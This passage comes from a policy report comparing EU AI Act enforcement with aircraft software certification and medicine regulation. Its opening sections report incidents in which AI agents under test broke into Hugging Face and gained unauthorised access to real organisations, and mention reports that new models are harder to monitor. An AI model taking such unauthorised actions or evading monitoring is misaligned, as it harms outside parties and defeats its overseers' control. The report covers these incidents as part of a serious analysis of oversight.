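Safeguards also give less lasting protection than the Zero Energy report might suggest. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. If open models match the latest advances as quickly, which AISI doesn't claim they will, a provider that tests its high-risk system once a year could face attackers with abilities that only a few companies had when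 it last tested.

### The AI Office's first questions

Tests of dangerous abilities can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which shows that testing needs containment. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October it described the security changes it had made.

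The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model so that its staff or independent experts it appoints can evaluate it. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as under the high-risk rules.

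Earlier in the year, the EU depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, as The Decoder noted when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos, and that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would obtain access "if needed" once the new powers began.

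The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documentation ready. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that companies leave out of their answers.

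The Commission later asked about particular incidents. Anthropic had disclosed in the summer that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Euronext reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. But according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

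In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case would have to settle whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Tests "in real world conditions" are not exempt, but the Act's definition of these describes planned trials, not accidental escapes. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development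 as well as its use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, and a serious failure during a test is evidence about how well they assess risk. If that argument fails, the Act will place few requirements on companies before release, when they know least about what a new model can do.

### Relying on what providers declare

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on EU leaders to fully enforce the rules. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined their open letter. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the amount of computing used. They urge the Commission to follow its requests for information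 with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The criticism is largely right. Under the code, the provider sets its own risk levels, runs most of the tests and writes the report that the AI Office reads. A provider that tested a model with too little computing power, or stopped before finding its most dangerous abilities, could honestly report a reassuring result. Even the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations depends on how much computation went into training, which the provider knows best.

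The code requires outside evaluators in most cases, misleading the AI Office can lead to a fine, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. The Zero Energy results show what an outside check can add. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, and AISI's tests supported that rating. AISI can't compel a company to give it a model, but the AI Office can. The office could start by repeating a sample of the evaluations that companies have already reported, with enough computing to find out whether the original tests stopped too soon.

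## Aviation: certifying machine learning in aircraft

Most high-risk AI systems in Europe will be able to go on sale without outside approval, but an airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation regulator has certified its design, including the software. Crashes caused by coding errors are extremely rare. The method behind that record requires engineers to specify what the software should do in enough detail to check every line of code, which nobody can do for a trained neural network.

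### From failure rates to software levels

Certification starts with what would happen if a system failed. US and European regulators expect any failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so system failures could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which leaves each one a rate of

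(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The severity of a failure also determines how carefully engineers must develop the software. The standard for this is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
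|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set coverage |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | No set coverage |

Developers must trace each requirement for the aircraft down to detailed software requirements, then to lines of code and to tests. They must also be able to trace in the other direction, and must justify or delete any line of code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

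Engineers write the tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the software should open the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer writes "or" instead of "and". At level B, two tests could be enough: one with both conditions true, when the reversers should open, and one with both false, when they should stay shut. The faulty code passes both. Level A also requires tests with only one condition true, and the test with the lever pulled in the air would expose the mistake.

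At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of the checking. At level A this applies to 30 of the 71 objectives.

Most of these measures are process controls, and the tests check individual requirements rather than measure a failure rate. DO-178C offers no way to calculate such a rate from how the software was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Level A therefore means that developers took the greatest care, but not that anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

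### Why testing can't prove the target

By the 3/n rule, that measurement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running one copy of software that just met this target would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

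They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This would work if the versions failed independently, but experiments suggested they don't, and proving independence at such low failure rates would itself take too much testing.

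Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can run test cases quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

### Where neural networks break the method

Engineers can write a requirement for a camera system that helps pilots land, such as "locate the runway to within a stated distance", but they can't break it down into detailed requirements that explain why one of the million weights in its neural network is 0.37 rather than 0.52. Training set those values, so engineers can't trace requirements below the top level.

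Code coverage also means much less for a neural network. The code that runs a network is mainly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers. A handful of photographs could exercise every line and both sides of every decision, yet reveal almost nothing about how the network handles a wet runway at dusk. An independent reviewer who reads the code will not find the gap either, because the gap is a missing set of photographs.

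### What the European regulator asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years developing a replacement for the steps that no longer work. Its fullest finished version is a March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. EASA first classifies a system by how much of the work it leaves to people.

| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts |
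| 2 | The system can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3 | The system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved |

The developer must then define the conditions in which the system will work. For a landing camera, these include the weather and the time of day. For the network itself, they also include image brightness and blur from vibration. Some limits depend on others, so the camera might have to work from three miles away in clear air but only from one mile in haze.

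These conditions determine what data the developer needs. The concept paper calls for written requirements on the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness, among other things. One suggested way to check completeness is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples for every combination of ranges. This is far more concrete than the EU AI Act's requirement that data be "sufficiently representative", but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six conditions with ten ranges each give a million combinations, and ten conditions give ten billion. Some features can't be divided into ranges, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in an image.

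The next stage is "learning assurance", which replaces the part of the old method that dealt with code. It is meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well on data it has never seen. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any items with the training or validation data. If the model does badly and the developer goes back to improve it, a new test set may be necessary, because otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the model until it passed the old one.

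The developer must also put a number on the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error rate in training and in real use. One formula in the concept paper gives an upper limit:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how complicated a pattern the model could fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If d is one million, n is ten million and δ is 5%, the limit is 0.55. A model with no errors in training could then be wrong more than half the time in flight, so the guarantee is useless. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests that developers use a large test set instead, where the 3/n rule applies again.

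Further tests cover unusual conditions, inputs from outside the defined conditions and inputs designed to fool the model. The developer then freezes the model, converts it to run on the aircraft's hardware and checks that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour. EASA will not accept a model that keeps learning in service. In operation, the system must detect conditions it wasn't designed for and record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. If the evidence leaves doubt about the model, the developer must reduce the remaining risk another way, for example with a conventional backup.

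Under the concept paper, developers must also assess whether users will lose skills, as the Polish endoscopists may have, and provide training to prevent this.

EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It says experience is limited and some methods of showing compliance don't exist yet. For models trained without labelled data, it will accept only level D. The restriction also makes statistical sense. Level C corresponds to one failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with 100 copies running day and night. At level B, the same 100 copies would need 34 years.

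### Still mostly proposals

The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to certified aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA made its first proposal for doing so, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It would turn much of the guidance for levels 1 and 2 into detailed specifications. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

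In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper for comment. It adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) listed these documents as proposals, and none was binding.

The industry standard is late as well. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which would guide the development of machine learning for aircraft much as DO-178C does for ordinary software. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with use cases and other supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

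The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency said that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency planned to take a direct part in AI projects, because of their "novel or unusual nature", and to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US national transportation library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

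The first uses are likely to be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected systems that warn of a runway overrun to come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### Proving something about a network

Mathematical proof can sometimes provide assurance about small neural networks that testing can't. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best advice for many encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. The networks were experimental, and the published standard uses tables.

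Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible instructions: no turn, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use.

Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 units, and a unit passes on its input if the number is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If it is known which units pass on their inputs, the network reduces to linear equations. But there are 2^300 possible combinations, a number with 91 digits, so no computer could try them all. The researchers' software searches for an input that would break a stated rule. It uses algebra to rule out large sets of combinations at once and examines a unit's two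 cases separately only when it has to. If a completed search finds no such input, the rule holds for every input in the stated range, including untested ones.

One rule concerned an aircraft 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left and approaching almost head-on. The software showed that the tested network always advises a strong right turn in this situation. It also found inputs that broke some of the other rules, and some checks ran out of time.

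This is much stronger evidence than a test that finds no errors, but it covers only the rules that someone thought to write. It doesn't show that the sensors supply correct numbers, or that a series of instructions will keep two aircraft apart. The software also rounded its numbers, so the results were not strictly proof.

ACAS Xu was unusually easy to verify because its designers already had a table of right answers and could state rules about distances and angles. A landing camera's input is a million pixels, and nobody can define "runway" as a range of pixel values. Researchers can show that small changes to one photograph won't alter the system's answer, but not that it will recognise every runway. EASA considers these methods promising but so far limited to such local checks.

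### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst recent failure of aircraft certification was that of the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not involve machine learning. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep angles, so it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

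The software met its requirements, so checking the code against them would not have prevented the crashes. The error was in the safety assessment, where Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the tests left out the other warnings a faulty sensor sets off, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the crews did. A congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Tests of human oversight can fail in the same way if planted errors arrive one at a time and without distractions.

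The inquiries also criticised how much of the checking Boeing did itself. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing raised the amount MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. A panel of ten aviation authorities found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Those employees still answered to a regulator, whereas the AI Act's internal control procedure lets a company assess its own CV-screening tool without answering to one before sale.

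After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if it was not repaired. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, but a second crash occurred less than five months after the first.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. The agency may not delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilot.

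These changes address the failure better than stricter rules for code would have. They also support the FAA's plan to involve itself directly in AI projects, since a manufacturer's assumptions are hardest to check when the technology is new.

### What other AI systems could borrow

Much of this would work outside aviation. A hospital regulator could require more evidence where a wrong summary might do more harm, and require developers to keep a test set they have never used for tuning. A supplier that had tested its software only on adults' records could have it warn anyone who enters a child's record. A regulator could also require its approval for each important update, as aviation authorities do, although this would be burdensome for products that change every month.

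The narrow scope of aircraft systems is harder to copy. ACAS Xu has five inputs and five possible instructions, while a general-purpose model accepts anything a user can type. Nobody can list all the conditions in which it will be used, or assign one level of severity to its failures, because the same model may write a poem and then suggest a drug dose. Regulators could more realistically certify a particular use of the model, such as summarising discharge records, with its own limits and tests.

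Aviation also learns from its accidents in a way other industries would struggle to match. A crash is almost impossible to hide, and the aircraft carries recorders built to survive it. Under international rules, investigators work separately from any process to assign blame, and they normally publish their findings for every airline and manufacturer to use. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many failures, such as a misread CV, are never treated as incidents.

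The developer of a popular chatbot can't use the 3/n rule on its false answers because most of them go unrecorded, whereas an airline would know if one of its aircraft had crashed. The chatbot does get enough use for the rule, since it can answer three billion questions far sooner than any fleet could fly three billion hours.

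## Medicines and medical devices: validation before use and monitoring after

Many of a drug's side effects look like ordinary illness, so they can go unnoticed almost as easily as a chatbot's false answers. Medicine regulators therefore require strong evidence before a drug goes on sale and keep collecting evidence for as long as people take it. They are now working out how to apply this approach to AI that helps make medicines, supplies evidence about them or works as a medical device.

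### Evidence before and after approval

The decisive trials of a drug usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. Before seeing any results, the company fixes the main outcome, such as deaths within a year, along with the number of patients and the method of analysis. Otherwise it could measure many outcomes and report the best one. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one "statistically significant" difference at the usual 5% level is

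1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The regulator then examines the data as well as the company's conclusions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives individual patients' records and often repeats the calculations. Approval also covers the manufacturing process, and inspectors visit the factories. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), explains in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that authorities increasingly rely on each other's inspections. In the EU, a named professional called a Qualified Person must certify that the factory made and tested each batch as the approval requires.

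Trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take it, up to 2,000 of them could suffer liver failure. Doctors and patients therefore report suspected side effects after approval, and companies must pass on the reports they receive.

These reports are hard to interpret because people send in only a small share of cases and nobody knows exactly how many took the drug. Regulators get around this by comparing reports with each other. Suppose 25 of the 500 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

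(25 / 500) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 5

A ratio this high is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug is the cause. Its users may have had liver disease already, or a news story about the drug may have led doctors to report more cases. If further studies confirm the danger, the regulator can add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

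*Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add rules on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The EMA's inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international network of medicine inspectorates. It covers models trained on data and used in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

Suppose workers at a factory check glass vials for cracks and specks, and the company wants a camera and a neural network to do this instead. The company must describe the model's intended use, including all common and rare variations in what the camera will see. Where relevant, it divides these into subgroups, such as small cracks, large cracks and specks. An expert in the process must approve the description before the acceptance tests begin.

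The same kind of expert also sets the acceptance thresholds before testing. These thresholds must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Article 9 of the EU AI Act lets the provider choose the thresholds.

If the workers catch 90% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 90%. Narrowly passing a small test is weak evidence that it does. If the model catches 364 of 400 cracked vials, or 91%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 93%, so the model may be worse than the workers. To show with 95% confidence that it catches more than 90%, it would need to catch about 371 of the 400. The draft requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", both overall and in each subgroup, but doesn't define "adequate".

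Many companies would first have to measure how well their workers perform. Drapeau argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most have never done so. The engineering society ISPE (2025) objected that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison is impossible, and asked that the rule apply only where comparison is possible. This objection is fair for a new process, but a factory that has inspected vials by hand for years can mix known defective ones into the line and count how many the workers find. Another weakness is that the rule would accept a model that catches 61% of the cracks if the workers catch only 60%.

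### Keeping the test data locked away

The draft's strictest rules require companies to keep test data separate from the data used to develop the model. A company can collect the test data after training ends or set it aside before training starts, provided the developers have never had access to the data set aside. The company must store this data in one place with no copies elsewhere and log everyone who opens or changes it. It must also record how many times it has used the data for testing, which would reveal repeated attempts to pass the same test.

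Storing training and test data in separate files is not enough to make them independent. If developers trained the model on a photograph of one cracked vial, a new photograph of the same vial generally can't go into the final test. Staff who have seen the test data shouldn't train the model. If a company is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the test data may train the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

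ISPE accepted the principle of independence but wanted to delete most of this detail, arguing that it may be very difficult to apply. The detail is worth keeping because an inspector can check an access log but not a general promise that the data stayed separate.

Before the test, the company also needs an approved plan for calculating the results. It must investigate and justify any failure to meet a threshold and any test data it left out. Reviewers look at which features led to the model's decisions, since a network might reject vials because of a smudge on the lens. The company should consider having the model label a vial "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

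Once the model is in use, the company must monitor its performance and check whether the inputs still resemble those the company described. For example, a dimming lamp could make cracks harder to see even if the software stays the same. Whenever the model, the equipment or the process changes, the company must decide whether to retest and justify any decision not to.

### Human review as a substitute for testing

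A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't clearly require monitoring of the person's training and consistency.

Even careful reviewers can miss a pattern when they check an AI system's outputs one at a time. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company built a tool that rated manufacturing incidents by risk, and its quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible on its own. When Bhandari's team compared several months of ratings, they found that the tool had rated every incident at one site medium or low. The model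 had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model searched for words such as "sterile" and gave lower ratings when it didn't find them, even to some incidents that deserved a high one.

Drapeau reports that an April 2026 warning letter from the US FDA criticised a manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate checks by its quality staff.

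### Why the draft excludes generative AI

The draft applies only to models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It says other models, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). They may be used for less critical work if qualified staff check that the outputs are suitable.

The draft doesn't explain this limit, but its history suggests a reason. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Suggested criteria for using AI/ML algorithms in GxP* (2021) already covered only models that stay fixed. In slides from the same year, Alstrup (2021), a medicines inspector, advised colleagues to look mainly at the test and its data rather than at the model's design and training. Alstrup later became rapporteur of the group drafting Annex 22, according to the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert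 Workshop* (2026). Judging a model mainly by its test, which is nearly the reverse of aviation's approach, works only if the factory uses the same model that passed the test. A model that keeps learning soon differs from the one tested.

Drapeau describes other difficulties with generative models. A factory can't inspect the data behind a model it bought, so it can't prove that its test cases were absent from that data. The model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached the answer. Its confidence scores may not show whether a statement is true. The supplier may also change the model without the factory noticing.

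The draft's own rules offer a way around the test data problem. A factory could test a language model on incident reports that its staff wrote after the developer finished training. It could also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't keep a version of the model unchanged. The other two problems are harder to solve.

Variable output is a weaker reason for the exclusion. Drapeau points out that human work varies too, and that manufacturers rely on biological tests with variable results. Making a model give the same answer every time wouldn't make its answers more accurate.

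### What respondents objected to

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the EMA (2026). Paris reports in *European GMP Regulations* (2026) that a main theme was that the guidance shouldn't ban particular technologies outright. ISPE argued that the draft never defines a "direct impact" on safety or quality, although the whole scope depends on it. It also found two categories, critical and non-critical, too crude, and recommended a graduated scale like the FDA's. The comments also included requests for a section on training data and bias, which the draft lacks.

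Cuddy said in May 2026 that the drafting group was considering whether to judge a model by its effect on products and patients instead of by its type. The EMA held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop's questions, including how reliably "guardrails" can catch hallucinations and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

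The EMA had expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft in early November. Drapeau thinks the final version may drop the ban.

The critics are right that a model's type is a crude guide to its risk. But under a rule based on impact, each manufacturer would be the first to assess its own risks and would have an incentive to rate them low, so the rules on thresholds and test data would matter even more. A sensible compromise would allow a language model to do a critical task if its version stays fixed and it performs as well as the people it replaces in a test on new data.

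### The FDA's seven steps

The graduated approach that ISPE prefers comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This draft guidance covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains that a company would establish the credibility of a model's output for one "context of use", so a model could be credible enough for one task but not another.

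In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every patient stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which patients don't need to stay? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model rates each patient's risk, and its rating alone decides who goes home |
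| 3. Assess the model's risk | High, because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Choose the data, the measures of performance and the tests, and discuss them with the FDA |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Test the model on patients whose data played no part in its development |
| 6. Document the results | Report them along with any departures from the plan |
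| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Compare the results with what this use requires |

The third step combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. If doctors also relied on a blood test, the model's influence would be smaller and the company could justify providing less evidence.

Suppose the model rates 600 test patients as low-risk and none of them has the reaction. By the 3/n rule, up to 1 in 200 such patients could have it. That may be too many for a reaction that can kill a patient at home, and lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 low-risk patients with no reactions. If the evidence falls short at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence to the decision, test further, add safeguards, change the model or give up on this use.

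The FDA sets no thresholds, so the framework depends on the company and the agency agreeing early on what is enough. The framework was still a draft in August 2026. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. But the FDA and the EMA jointly published guiding principles for AI in drug development in January 2026.

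### Approving a device's changes in advance

A drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, but the makers of AI medical devices want to keep improving their software. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

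Suppose the FDA has cleared software that flags suspected brain bleeds on scans, so that radiologists read those scans first. It works with scanners from two manufacturers and catches 90% of bleeds. An imaginary plan might look like this:

| Change | In the plan? | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more scans from the same scanners | Yes | Catches at least as many bleeds as the version the FDA cleared, with no more false alarms |
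| Add a third manufacturer's scanners | Yes | Catches at least 85% of bleeds on those scanners |
| Use the software on children | No | New application |
| Dismiss scans without a radiologist | No | New application |

The company retrains the model and tests it on 500 new scans that show bleeds. The retrained model catches 425 of the 450 bleeds on the original scanners, compared with 405 for the cleared version, and 40 of the 50 (80%) on the third manufacturer's scanners. If false alarms haven't increased, the company can release the update for the original scanners but not for the third manufacturer's. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 67% to 89%, so the software may be good enough for the third manufacturer's scanners too. The company should collect more scans from them to find out.

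The comparison with the cleared version is important because small losses can add up across updates. If the plan allowed each update to detect two percentage points fewer bleeds than the one before, five updates could reduce the detection rate from 90% to 80% while staying within the plan's limits.

The company runs these tests itself, and the FDA doesn't examine each update before release. But the agency has agreed to the tests and thresholds beforehand, which makes it harder for the company to loosen them later. Article 43 of the EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. A notified body can examine the plan if it carries out the first assessment, but the provider of a CV-screening tool does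 that assessment itself and so approves its own plan.

A fixed list of changes suits a device with one narrow task but is harder to apply to generative AI. The FDA has asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Recalls among 950 cleared devices

FDA clearance doesn't guarantee that a device works well on patients. Nearly all AI devices in the United States go through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a prospective trial in patients.

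*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

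The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, that odds ratio would mean about 10% of the others were.

This doesn't prove that missing validation causes recalls. Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, and others may have tested their devices without publishing the results. The link may also be weaker than it looks. Among 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, those without information on clinical studies had a recall hazard about 1.4 times as high as those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from a slightly lower hazard to one 3.5 times as high.

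Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. A simpler explanation is that their products are in wider use, so more people can discover a fault. The analysis didn't adjust for the number of units sold.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of performance. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault could count several times. It left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. Devices cleared after 2022 also had little time to fail. A device that misses tumours may never be recalled if nobody compares its results with later diagnoses. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers. The outlet also cites a review which found that AI programs with strong data before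 approval frequently do worse in varied clinical settings.

Lee and colleagues propose testing devices on patients before clearance, or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiry date seems particularly suitable for AI, because it would make the maker measure performance in the hospitals that use the device.

### Where the medical model fits other AI

The "no decrease" rule would be easy to apply to hiring. Before buying a CV-screening tool, an employer could measure how often its recruiters reject suitable applicants, overall and for each group, and refuse any tool that does worse. New York's bias audits do not include this comparison.

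Randomised trials are also possible for narrow tools. A hospital could assign wards at random to AI-written or ordinary summaries and compare medication errors. But such a trial might take two years, during which the supplier might replace the model several times. The result would remain useful only if a shorter test, agreed in advance, could show that each new version was at least as good.

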